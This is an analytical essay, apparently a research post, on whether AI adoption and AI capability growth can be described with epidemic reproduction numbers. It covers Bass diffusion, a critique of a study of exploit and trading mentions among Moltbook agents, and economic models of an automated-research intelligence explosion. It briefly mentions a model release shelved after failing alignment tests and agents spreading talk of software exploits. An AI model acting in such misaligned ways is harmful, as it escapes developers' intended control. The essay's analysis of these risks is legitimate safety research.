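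Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mention it, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except to show that it was not AI.

A speed-up at OpenAI raises a similar question. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. gw (2026) replies in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of ordinary human research to plenty of unused compute, and the gains came all at once. That would produce a sharp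 break in the trend without any help from AI.

The ECI did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others from producing longer answers. An analyst with only one of the two measures would have drawn a different conclusion about whether OpenAI had sped up.

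### Evidence that could separate the causes

AI use, staff numbers and training methods at Anthropic all changed within about a year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the speed-up. Epidemiologists likewise could not separate the effects of lockdowns from those of voluntary caution when both began within the same two weeks.

AI assistance can affect only the models that researchers develop after they start using it, and dprkay guesses that improvements to initial training take three to six months to show up. Coding agents that became much better in late 2025 could therefore hardly have caused a break that October. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more at that point.

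If so, the single straight line since October 2025 means either that the other factors faded about as fast as AI assistance grew, or that growth kept accelerating during 2026 and the line averages over the acceleration. Dated scores for every internal model, including failed ones, would help show which. A second rise in slope without a new training method would be good evidence for AI assistance. A return to the old pace would favour a one-off gain.

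Comparing companies would also help. nostalgebraist's explanation would gain support if other companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning without using AI much in their research and still doubled their pace once.

Anthropic could measure its software progress by training small models with its methods from October 2025 and from today, using equal compute. To measure how much AI contributed, it could randomly assign some research projects to use last year's AI tools and compare the results. This experiment would be expensive, and ideas would spread between projects. It would be cheaper to study how research output changes when staff lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the research, such as an outage.

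### Responses to the measurement

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

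The disagreement began with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

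Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

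The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot show whether the pace is 1.97 or 2.03 times the old one. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads the policy. If the policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, Anthropic has crossed it. If the policy requires AI alone to have doubled the pace, METR's 80% figure puts Anthropic just short. British officials faced the same difficulty when they based a decision about schools on an R_t of 1.01.

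The threshold affects growth only if Anthropic responds to it by slowing its research or moving staff to safety work. It can affect the reported speed-up sooner, because a company has a reason to prefer the analysis that keeps the reported figure below 2.

Release decisions mostly affect the public record of AI capabilities. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next public model after GPT-6 Astra was therefore GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, so the record shows a longer pause and a larger step than it would have with GPT-6.1 in between. Actual capability growth would have slowed only if OpenAI also stopped using GPT-6.1 in its research, or took researchers off other work to fix it.

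Training aimed at benchmark skills can raise scores without improving anything else, for example by teaching a model the format of a coding test. If it makes the model better at programming in general, the model may also speed up the research that produces its successor, which would change the rate of capability growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch AI's. dprkay suggests that benchmark designers and developers may react to each other so closely that scores tend to form straight lines however the underlying ability changes.

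Limiting one measure of AI progress could lead developers to seek gains that it doesn't capture. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's account of Anthropic's reply, companies at the limit would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning instead. Pretraining loss would then stop falling while capability kept rising.

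## Does the use of AI spread like an infection?

The use of AI spreads partly like an infection, because companies copy competitors that use it and people try tools their colleagues recommend. But every infection comes from an earlier one, whereas a person can start using AI without contact with a user, for example after seeing an advertisement or because an employer has bought a subscription. A reproduction number for adoption would have to exclude these people, who are hard to identify.

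### Outside influence and imitation

Marketing researchers have had a model of this mixture since Frank Bass published *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If F is the share of potential users who have already adopted a product, the model is

dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

In the Bass model, each person who has not yet adopted a product does so at rate p because of outside influence, such as advertising, plus rate qF because of earlier adopters, where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The p term is like imported infections and the q term is like local ones. Bass applied the model to past sales of eleven durable goods, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

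Suppose a product has a million potential users, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are typical values for consumer goods. When 10,000 people use it, about 33,500 new users a year adopt it, but only about 3,800 of them do so by imitating earlier users. Attributing every adoption to imitation would therefore overestimate imitation by a factor of about nine. Once half the potential users have adopted, imitation accounts for 86% of new adoption, so the same mistake matters much less.

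*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the model's many extensions. In one version, which tracks individuals, each earlier adopter raises everyone else's adoption rate by the same small amount. In the renewal equation, this means that every past adopter has equal weight, however long ago they adopted. Their influence never ends, so q alone does not give a finite reproduction number.

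Another extension lets users quit at rate μ. Without outside influence or random noise, it becomes

dF/dt = qF(1 − F) − μF

This is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, which epidemiologists use for infections that leave no immunity. An average user stays for 1/μ years, so the basic reproduction number, R0, is q/μ. If q is 0.38 and 10% of users quit each year, R0 is 3.8. Use stops growing when new users only replace those who leave, which happens at F = 1 − 1/R0, or 74%. R0 can therefore be calculated as 1/(1 − F), but only if F is the share of people using the product once growth has stopped.

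### Do firms catch AI from each other?

Quantitative models of how AI spreads are still rare, according to the literature review in *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026). In the largest study it cites, *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (2023), Dahlke, Beck and colleagues collected the websites of 1.14 million firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2022. They trained a language model to separate firms that merely mentioned AI from firms that described it as part of their products or work, and counted the second group as adopters. Only 1.5% of firms were adopters.

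They then used hyperlinks between websites to map connections among 380,805 of these firms. A firm was more likely to have adopted AI if more of the firms in its region or industry had done so. When the share of adopters in its industry was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's probability of having adopted AI was about 2 points higher, a large difference given the average of 1.5%. Firms with links to adopters were also more likely to have adopted AI, especially if the links were mutual. Mutual links to firms that only mentioned AI had no clear effect.

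These findings are consistent with contagion, but the contagion measures add fairly little to the prediction. A model based mainly on a firm's own characteristics, industry and region had a pseudo-R², a measure of fit, of 0.207. Adding the main contagion measures raised it only to 0.25, on a somewhat smaller sample. Much of that gain came from the number of links a firm has in the network around AI firms. Part of it probably reflects how the network was built, since it seems to include all of an AI firm's links but only those links of other firms that connect them to AI firms.

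Dahlke and colleagues say their results are correlational. The website data come from a single quarter, so they cannot show which of two linked firms adopted AI first, or whether the firms linked up because both already used it.

An experiment gives better evidence of imitation. For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries in late 2025. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Firms underestimated the domestic share by 14 percentage points on average. The researchers then told a random half the true figures. Those firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest.

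Because firms were chosen at random to receive the figures, similarity between firms cannot explain the difference. Baumann and colleagues estimate that a firm raised its planned AI share by 0.57 points for each extra percentage point of domestic competitors it expected to invest. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect. An earlier Italian experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), found a similar response for robotics but no significant one for AI, although it could not rule out a modest effect.

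The 0.57 relates the share of other firms investing in AI to the share of its budget that one firm plans to spend on AI. It resembles a reproduction number below 1 but isn't one, because the firm can respond fully without any new firm adopting AI. The firm's plans may also change.

A firm may also need to see more than one example before it copies. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), simulated firms go digital when enough of their better-performing neighbours have. If every firm needed to see two successful adopters, a lone adopter would convert nobody and R0 would be zero, but two adopters with the same neighbours could start a cascade. The simulated firms did not need a second example in the sparse networks the study examined, but real firms might.

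### Launches, price cuts and purchases

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the clearest case of outside influence. Many households gained access on the same day, and *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes rapid uptake afterwards, particularly outside work. Word of mouth surely helped, but uptake began when it did because OpenAI chose that date, not because the number of earlier users was growing.

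The pattern is less clear for AI use at work. Anthropic (2025) cites 40% of US employees using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. If everyone is a potential user, that increase fits exactly with either pure imitation, with q of about 0.49 a year, or pure outside influence, with p of about 0.14. Over the next two years, imitation would bring the share to 64% and outside influence to 55%, so a model that fits past growth could still forecast poorly.

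Comparing places with different numbers of users could help. In one extension of the Bass model, a price cut multiplies the whole adoption rate, p + qF. The table gives the yearly rate at which non-users adopt in two otherwise identical towns, with the same p and q as before.

| Change | Town where 2% use AI | Town where 20% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| Launch campaign doubles p | 6.8% | 13.6% |
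| Imitation doubles q | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Price cut doubles the whole rate | 7.5% | 21.2% |

The campaign adds 3 points in both towns, while stronger imitation adds ten times as much in the second town as in the first. A national total would not show these differences.

Existing data show large gaps between countries and between industries, with several possible causes. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of firms investing in AI ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, rising very quickly in technology and more slowly elsewhere. Technology companies may be copying each other, or they may have more engineers and more uses for AI.

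Buying access to AI and using it can also follow different patterns. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on research showing that use of a new technology often spreads gradually within a firm after the purchase. A sales campaign could prompt the purchase and contact between colleagues could lead to the later growth, although employees might also work out uses on their own. In the European survey, 30% of firms did not use AI and another 32% used it very infrequently. The number of people who have ever used AI would therefore be a poor measure of how much they use it now.

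Direct measurements of how price cuts affect AI use are hard to find, but theory suggests that the effects of a cut could last. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy more successful peers and lose skill while they rely on AI. If expert work without AI is worth 1, experts start to adopt AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With one set of assumptions about how fast skills change, a population that relies on AI returns to working without it only when the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32. A long enough period of low prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after prices rise again. In the SIS model, by contrast, the effect of a temporary rise in transmission eventually disappears.

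Revenue can make AI use seem to be spreading faster when it isn't. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant and the calculation involves no contagion.

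### Contagion, common causes and similar people

An S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence of contagion. Suppose a subscription gets cheaper every month, and each of 100 firms buys it once the price falls below the most that firm will pay. If 2 firms buy in the first month and 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 buy in the following months, total adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The Bass model would fit this curve with a substantial imitation coefficient, q, even if no firm knew that any other had bought.

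Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, showed that the Bass model can arise from differences in consumers' propensity to buy. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004) make a similar point about S-shaped curves in general. A good fit to the Bass model therefore does not show that q measures imitation.

Data on which firms are connected do not fully solve the problem, because connected firms tend to be alike. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found in Danish data that larger firms and firms with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI. If two such firms do business together, both may adopt AI in the same year for separate reasons. They may also start using AI at the same time because a supplier adds it to software they both already use.

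Researchers have tried several ways to separate these explanations:

- Dahlke and colleagues used two waves of a Swiss survey to test whether earlier adoption and links to AI firms together predicted later adoption. They did, which the researchers call a slight indication. Knowing the order of events helps, but a common cause can reach one firm before another.
- *Measuring Contagion in the Diffusion of Consumer Packaged Goods* analysed individual purchases of 67 new products while allowing for differences between times and places. It found contagion for many of them. This approach can only adjust for differences that the model includes.
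- A shuffling test keeps the same adopters but randomly rearranges their dates. If adoption dates within groups cluster more closely than in the shuffled data, chance is an unlikely explanation. A product launch or news story that reaches one group first would also pass the test.
- Random assignment, as in the European experiment, deals with both similarity and common causes. It works well for information, but assigning real firms to use AI so that researchers can watch their neighbours would be much harder.

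### An R0 for AI agents

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) apply R0 directly to AI agents. They studied Moltbook, a social network where people take part only through AI agents they set up, and collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the first 12 days after its launch on 28 January 2026. They searched the posts for keywords referring to 47 capabilities and reported an R0 for each of three categories: 3.53 for dual-use capabilities such as trading, 2.33 for benign ones such as programming in Python, and 1.26 for risky ones such as software exploits.

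These figures describe mentions, not working skills. An agent can discuss an exploit without being able to carry it out, and Zerhoudi and colleagues say they cannot tell from posts whether it can. They argue that exposure sets an upper limit on how fast a capability can spread, but an agent can also gain a capability without learning about it on Moltbook, when its owner installs a tool or switches to a better model.

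They also shuffled the timing of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping each agent in the same communities. The timing patterns of dual-use and benign mentions were unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005), but the pattern for risky mentions was not (p = 0.993). The test therefore does not support contagion in the category where it would be most worrying.

Even the positive results could have another cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves mainly argue that nobody can tell from a post whether an agent acted independently or followed its owner's hidden instructions. If many owners read the same article and told their agents to write about trading, the mentions would cluster without any agent influencing another.

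### Checking the reported R0

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated R0 as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents who had mentioned a capability in the category by the end of the period. In the SIS model, this formula applies to the share active at equilibrium, but f includes every agent that mentioned the capability even once, so it is the wrong share to use. It also counts individual agents, although their SIS model treats whole communities as infected or susceptible.

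Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents mention a tool because their owners told them to. Each mention leads to half a new one on average, so the true reproduction number is 0.5. The mentions die out after reaching about 200 agents, so f is 0.2 and the formula gives 1.25. The formula can never give a value below 1, because f cannot be negative. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that any adoption produces an R0 above 1, and say that the differences between categories are what matter.

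Those differences mostly reflect how common the words are. About 72% of the agents that mentioned any capability mentioned a dual-use one, which gives 3.53. The calculation leaves out the agents that mentioned none, and including them lowers the range for the three categories from 1.26–3.53 to 1.09–1.39, even though the agents' behaviour is the same.

Growth rates do not support large differences in R0 either. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours across the categories. If the generation interval were 12 hours in every category, R0 would range from about 1.9 to 2.1. Zerhoudi and colleagues made the two methods agree by allowing generation intervals from 5 to 39 hours, but they did not measure those intervals. Much of the growth may also have come from new agents joining a site that had just opened.

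Zerhoudi and colleagues claim that mentions are hard to suppress. They modelled several cuts in transmission, and R0 stayed above 1 in every category even after a 70% cut combined with faster recovery (communities dropping a topic sooner). They state that a cut of X multiplies R0 by 1 − X. The two middle columns below apply that rule to the study's starting values and do not appear in the study itself.

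| Category | Reported R0 | 30% cut, recalculated | 70% cut, recalculated | 70% cut with faster recovery, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 3.53 | 2.47 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 1.63 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

Under the stated rule, a 30% cut brings the reproduction number for risky mentions below 1, and a 70% cut does the same for benign mentions. The number for dual-use mentions stays just above 1 after a 70% cut, but it would fall below 1 if recovery were also more than about 6% faster.

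The reported numbers appear to come from reducing f instead of R0. For dual-use mentions, f is 0.717. Cutting it by 30% gives 0.502, and 1/(1 − 0.502) is 2.01, which matches the study's figure. Cutting R0 by 30%, the stated rule, gives 2.47. Multiplying f by 0.15 also reproduces all three values in the last column, which would be a 70% cut followed by a halving, perhaps to represent faster recovery.

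No intervention could count as successful under this method. Even if only one agent in a thousand still mentioned a capability, the formula would give an R0 of 1.001. These calculations therefore do not support the claim that mentions resist suppression. The recalculated values do not prove that suppression would work either, because they start from the same unreliable estimates of R0.

A better estimate would need records of which posts each agent read and when communities stopped discussing a capability. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest removing posts and tracking what happens next. If a platform removed them from randomly chosen communities and later mentions fell only there, that would be good evidence that agents were picking up the topic from each other.

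## Can capability growth be written as a renewal process?

An analyst can write a renewal equation for AI capability, but the reproduction number it gives depends heavily on the scale of measurement. Capability has no unit that can be counted, unlike adoption, which can be counted in people, firms or agents. Economists who study automated AI research use a different threshold, the point where growth starts to speed up.

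### The closest equation

Let G_t be the capability gained in quarter t, measured as the rise in the best model's score. The closest equivalent of the renewal equation is

G_t = R × Σ w_s G_(t−s) + X_t

The weights w_s add up to 1 and describe how long a gain takes to help produce later ones. R is the total later gain that one unit of gain produces. X_t is the gain from outside the loop, through more computing power and money, like imported cases in an epidemic.

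With outside input, progress can continue even when R is below 1, as in Burtsev's model. If that input, X, stays constant, the quarterly gain settles at X/(1 − R). Similarly, infected travellers can keep a small outbreak going in a town where each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

The equation also allows the same speed-up to come from more outside input, X, or from a higher R. Suppose a score rises by 0.088 units a quarter and half of that gain comes from X, so R is 0.5. If investment doubles X, the quarterly gain climbs toward 0.176. If X stays the same and R rises to 0.75, the gain climbs toward the same level more slowly. After two quarters, it has made 44% of the increase, compared with 75% when X doubles. Noisy scores would rarely separate these paths, so the analyst needs independent data on X.

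Ho and colleagues provide a rough figure for R. They compared Llama models of different sizes, trained with the same methods, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability. Over the period they studied, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come from better algorithms with compute held fixed. If compute were the only outside input, R would be 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55. Their range for the algorithmic part, 0.1 to 0.5 units, puts R between 0.2 and 0.9. The true value would be lower, because human researchers, another outside input, produced much of the algorithmic gain.

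### Infections, generations and depletion

In a renewal model of capability growth, one unit of capability gain would have to stand for an infection. But nobody can trace a unit of gain to the earlier unit that caused it, and the size of the unit is arbitrary. The choice of unit changes the error bars, because Cori and colleagues' method bases its precision on the number of infections. One quarter's gain after the 2024 break was about 0.17 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale, or roughly four ECI points. For the same data, the Cori formula would put the standard deviation of R at 92% of its mean on the original scale and 45% in ECI points.

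A better counterpart to the generation interval is the time from a gain in one model to the gain it makes possible in the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that training runs can take three months or more, while developers can use some software improvements in research almost immediately. The weights would therefore have to cover a wide range of delays.

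Those delays could also shrink as AI improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a developer who uses a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency to cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. The renewal equation assumes fixed weights, so it would fit worst during the kind of acceleration analysts most want to detect.

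Depletion corresponds to using up the easiest ideas. Unlike the number of susceptible people in an SIR model, the number of useful ideas left is unknown. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. At the roughly sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, that is 8 to 21 years of progress. New ideas may also become available, because larger computers make it possible to find algorithms that only work at a larger scale, much as births add susceptible people in the case of measles.

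Recovery has no counterpart in capability growth, because a better training method can go on helping every later model, whereas an infected person eventually stops infecting others. If all past gains helped equally for ever, R would not be finite, for the same reason as in the Bass model. Each quarter's gain would be a fixed fraction of all gains so far, and any positive fraction gives exponential growth, so there would be no threshold at 1. To get a finite R, the modeller has to assume that old gains stop helping, for example because only the newest model contributes to research.

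### One history, several reproduction numbers

The simplest version assumes that each gain affects only the next quarter and there is no outside input. R is then this quarter's gain divided by last quarter's. The table is a new calculation from Ho and colleagues' two slopes, 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, and their formula for converting capability into time horizons. They did not calculate R themselves.

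| Scale | R before the break | R in the first quarter after it | R from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Time horizon | 1.38 | 3.20 | 1.89 |
| Success rate on a benchmark where the failure rate is e^(−C) | 0.92 | 1.72 | 0.84 |

All three rows describe the same models. On the capability index, R returns to 1 after one quarter, although progress stays almost twice as fast as before. On the time-horizon scale, R settles at a higher value because horizons grow exponentially and the growth rate has gone up. On the hypothetical benchmark in the last row, the speed-up eventually lowers R because faster progress uses up the remaining failures sooner.

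The assumed interval also affects R on the time-horizon scale. If each gain took two quarters to produce the next, R would be 1.91 before the break and 3.57 well after it. On the index, R would still be 1 in both periods.

The index's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect these results, because R here compares differences between scores. Nonlinear rescaling, such as converting capability into hours with an exponential formula, does affect them, and using differences can't prevent this.

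The equation would also fit the raw data poorly, which is hard to see from the smooth slopes. Record ECI scores were so rare before the break that the best score did not rise in most quarters. R would be zero in a quarter without a record, and calculating it for the next quarter would require dividing by zero.

Other measures of acceleration have the same weakness. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes detecting acceleration from the third derivative of a capability score, divided by the score. Steady progress on the capability index gives zero, but the same progress expressed as time horizons gives a positive value, which would count as a jolt. Orban tested the method only on simulated data, so the choice of scale did not arise.

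### Does any scale have the right units?

Some critics argue that AI scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them. If so, neither R nor the question of whether progress has doubled in speed is meaningful.

One objection to the ECI is that distances on the index depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic curve, apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, C and e^C would fit the data equally well. IQ tests have a similar problem. Psychologists defined the scale so that the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130, but the two steps may not be equal amounts of intelligence.

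Hours are real units, but each additional hour may not represent the same increase in capability. METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined, which few people believe.

The best reply is that some scales predict things people care about. Ho and colleagues' capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%. If the distances between scores were arbitrary, the scores would be unlikely to track a separate measure so closely. However, METR also fits logistic curves, and both measures draw heavily on programming tasks, so they could share some distortions.

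Even a perfect fit would not settle which scale to use for R, because an index that predicts the logarithm of the time horizon also predicts the horizon itself, and R differs between the two. The scale has to suit the question. If the question is whether AI speeds up its own development, the natural unit is research output, which a company could measure. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that research productivity is 9% higher per ECI point. With scores rising by 14 points a year, productivity gains would grow by a factor of about 1.35 from one quarter to the next, which would be R on this scale.

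### A threshold for speeding up

The main theory of automated research uses this kind of unit. It measures software efficiency, A, by how little computing power a task needs. If A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

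growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves, and θ is a constant.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1.

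Forethought illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If that pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but they may lie far above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

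This threshold is easy to confuse with R = 1.

| | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number, R | New infections decline | New infections stay constant | New infections grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time |
| Returns to research effort, λ/β | Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer | Software improves exponentially, with a fixed doubling time | Each doubling takes less time than the last |

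An epidemic with a constant R of 2 takes as long to double in the tenth generation as in the first. Software with returns of 1 also grows exponentially, but with returns of 2 its growth rate keeps increasing.

The thresholds coincide if R refers to gains in the logarithm of A. Returns of 1 then produce equal gains every quarter, so R is 1, and higher returns push R above 1. The ECI is roughly a scale of this kind, because capability rises about linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If R on the ECI stayed above 1 for several quarters, growth would keep accelerating. In the fitted 2024 trend, R exceeded 1 only once. On the time-horizon scale, an R above 1 shows only that exponential growth continues. Even on the ECI, a long run above 1 could come from outside input, such as a rapid expansion of computing power.

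Growth also speeds up only if AI does enough of the research. If the human staff stays the same size and AI work can fully replace theirs, AI's share of total effort must exceed β/λ, which is two-thirds with returns of 1.5. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that figure were AI's share of effort, growth would speed up only with returns of almost 4. But the figure was 1% in March, so this obstacle could disappear quickly.

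Returns of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence. But Forethought suggests that people might hold growth near that point by adding barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, as they did with COVID-19 restrictions. In the simple feedback model of an epidemic, R settled at 1 for the same reason.

### Estimates of the returns

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns in five areas of software.

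| Area | Returns to research effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues measured effort on the chess program Stockfish by the number of tests its developers run each day, which the developers publish. There are also 255 measurements of the program's strength. The data still can't rule out returns above 1. A cruder method, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives 2.4 for the same program. This is almost three times as high and changes the prediction from a slowdown to an acceleration.

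In the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each and measured effort by the number of published authors. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The intervals also assume that the law is right, and a single data point is not enough to test it.

They still had to choose a scale when measuring efficiency. They used a formula from the Stockfish project to convert chess ratings, counting about 99 more points as a doubling of efficiency. Their general rule is to choose a measure of A that eventually grows exponentially when effort does. This rule is sensible, but it builds part of the theory into the data.

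Effort is also endogenous, because researchers move into areas that look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable in the chess data and found none they trusted. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the data, not λ and β separately. In data for the whole US economy, the correlation between researchers and productivity is 0.97, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they try to estimate both R and the generation interval from steady growth.

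Forethought raised these estimates because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after initial training. Its best guess is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. The lower range depends on a judgement about how much past progress came from growing compute, so it is only an informed guess.

A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025) gives central estimates of returns from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if returns stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

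### Can researchers do without more compute?

The calculation assumes that more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. They may not be able to, because they need compute to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the threshold changes. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research:

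- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, and growth still accelerates when λ/β is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of research effort multiplies the returns. With a share of one half, returns of 1.5 count as only 0.75, and growth slows down.
- If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

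They estimated σ by measuring how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their 27 yearly observations of these companies between 2014 and 2024 gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then allowed for the growing size of the experiments. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing models, each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow, even while compute gets cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

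The data are not enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs the model is supposed to compare.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also considers the bottleneck. Their calculation suggests that allowing for it reduces the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

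A bottleneck could still allow a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case in which σ is about 0.83, so lasting acceleration is impossible, but unlimited AI labour would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour start with equal weight, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 30 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5. Over the next few years, how far σ is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is below 1.

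Past progress may also have depended on compute in a less obvious way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain came from better data and from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. It also argues that some earlier estimates of software progress were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But if the largest gains appear only at larger scales, researchers with fixed hardware might never find the next ones.

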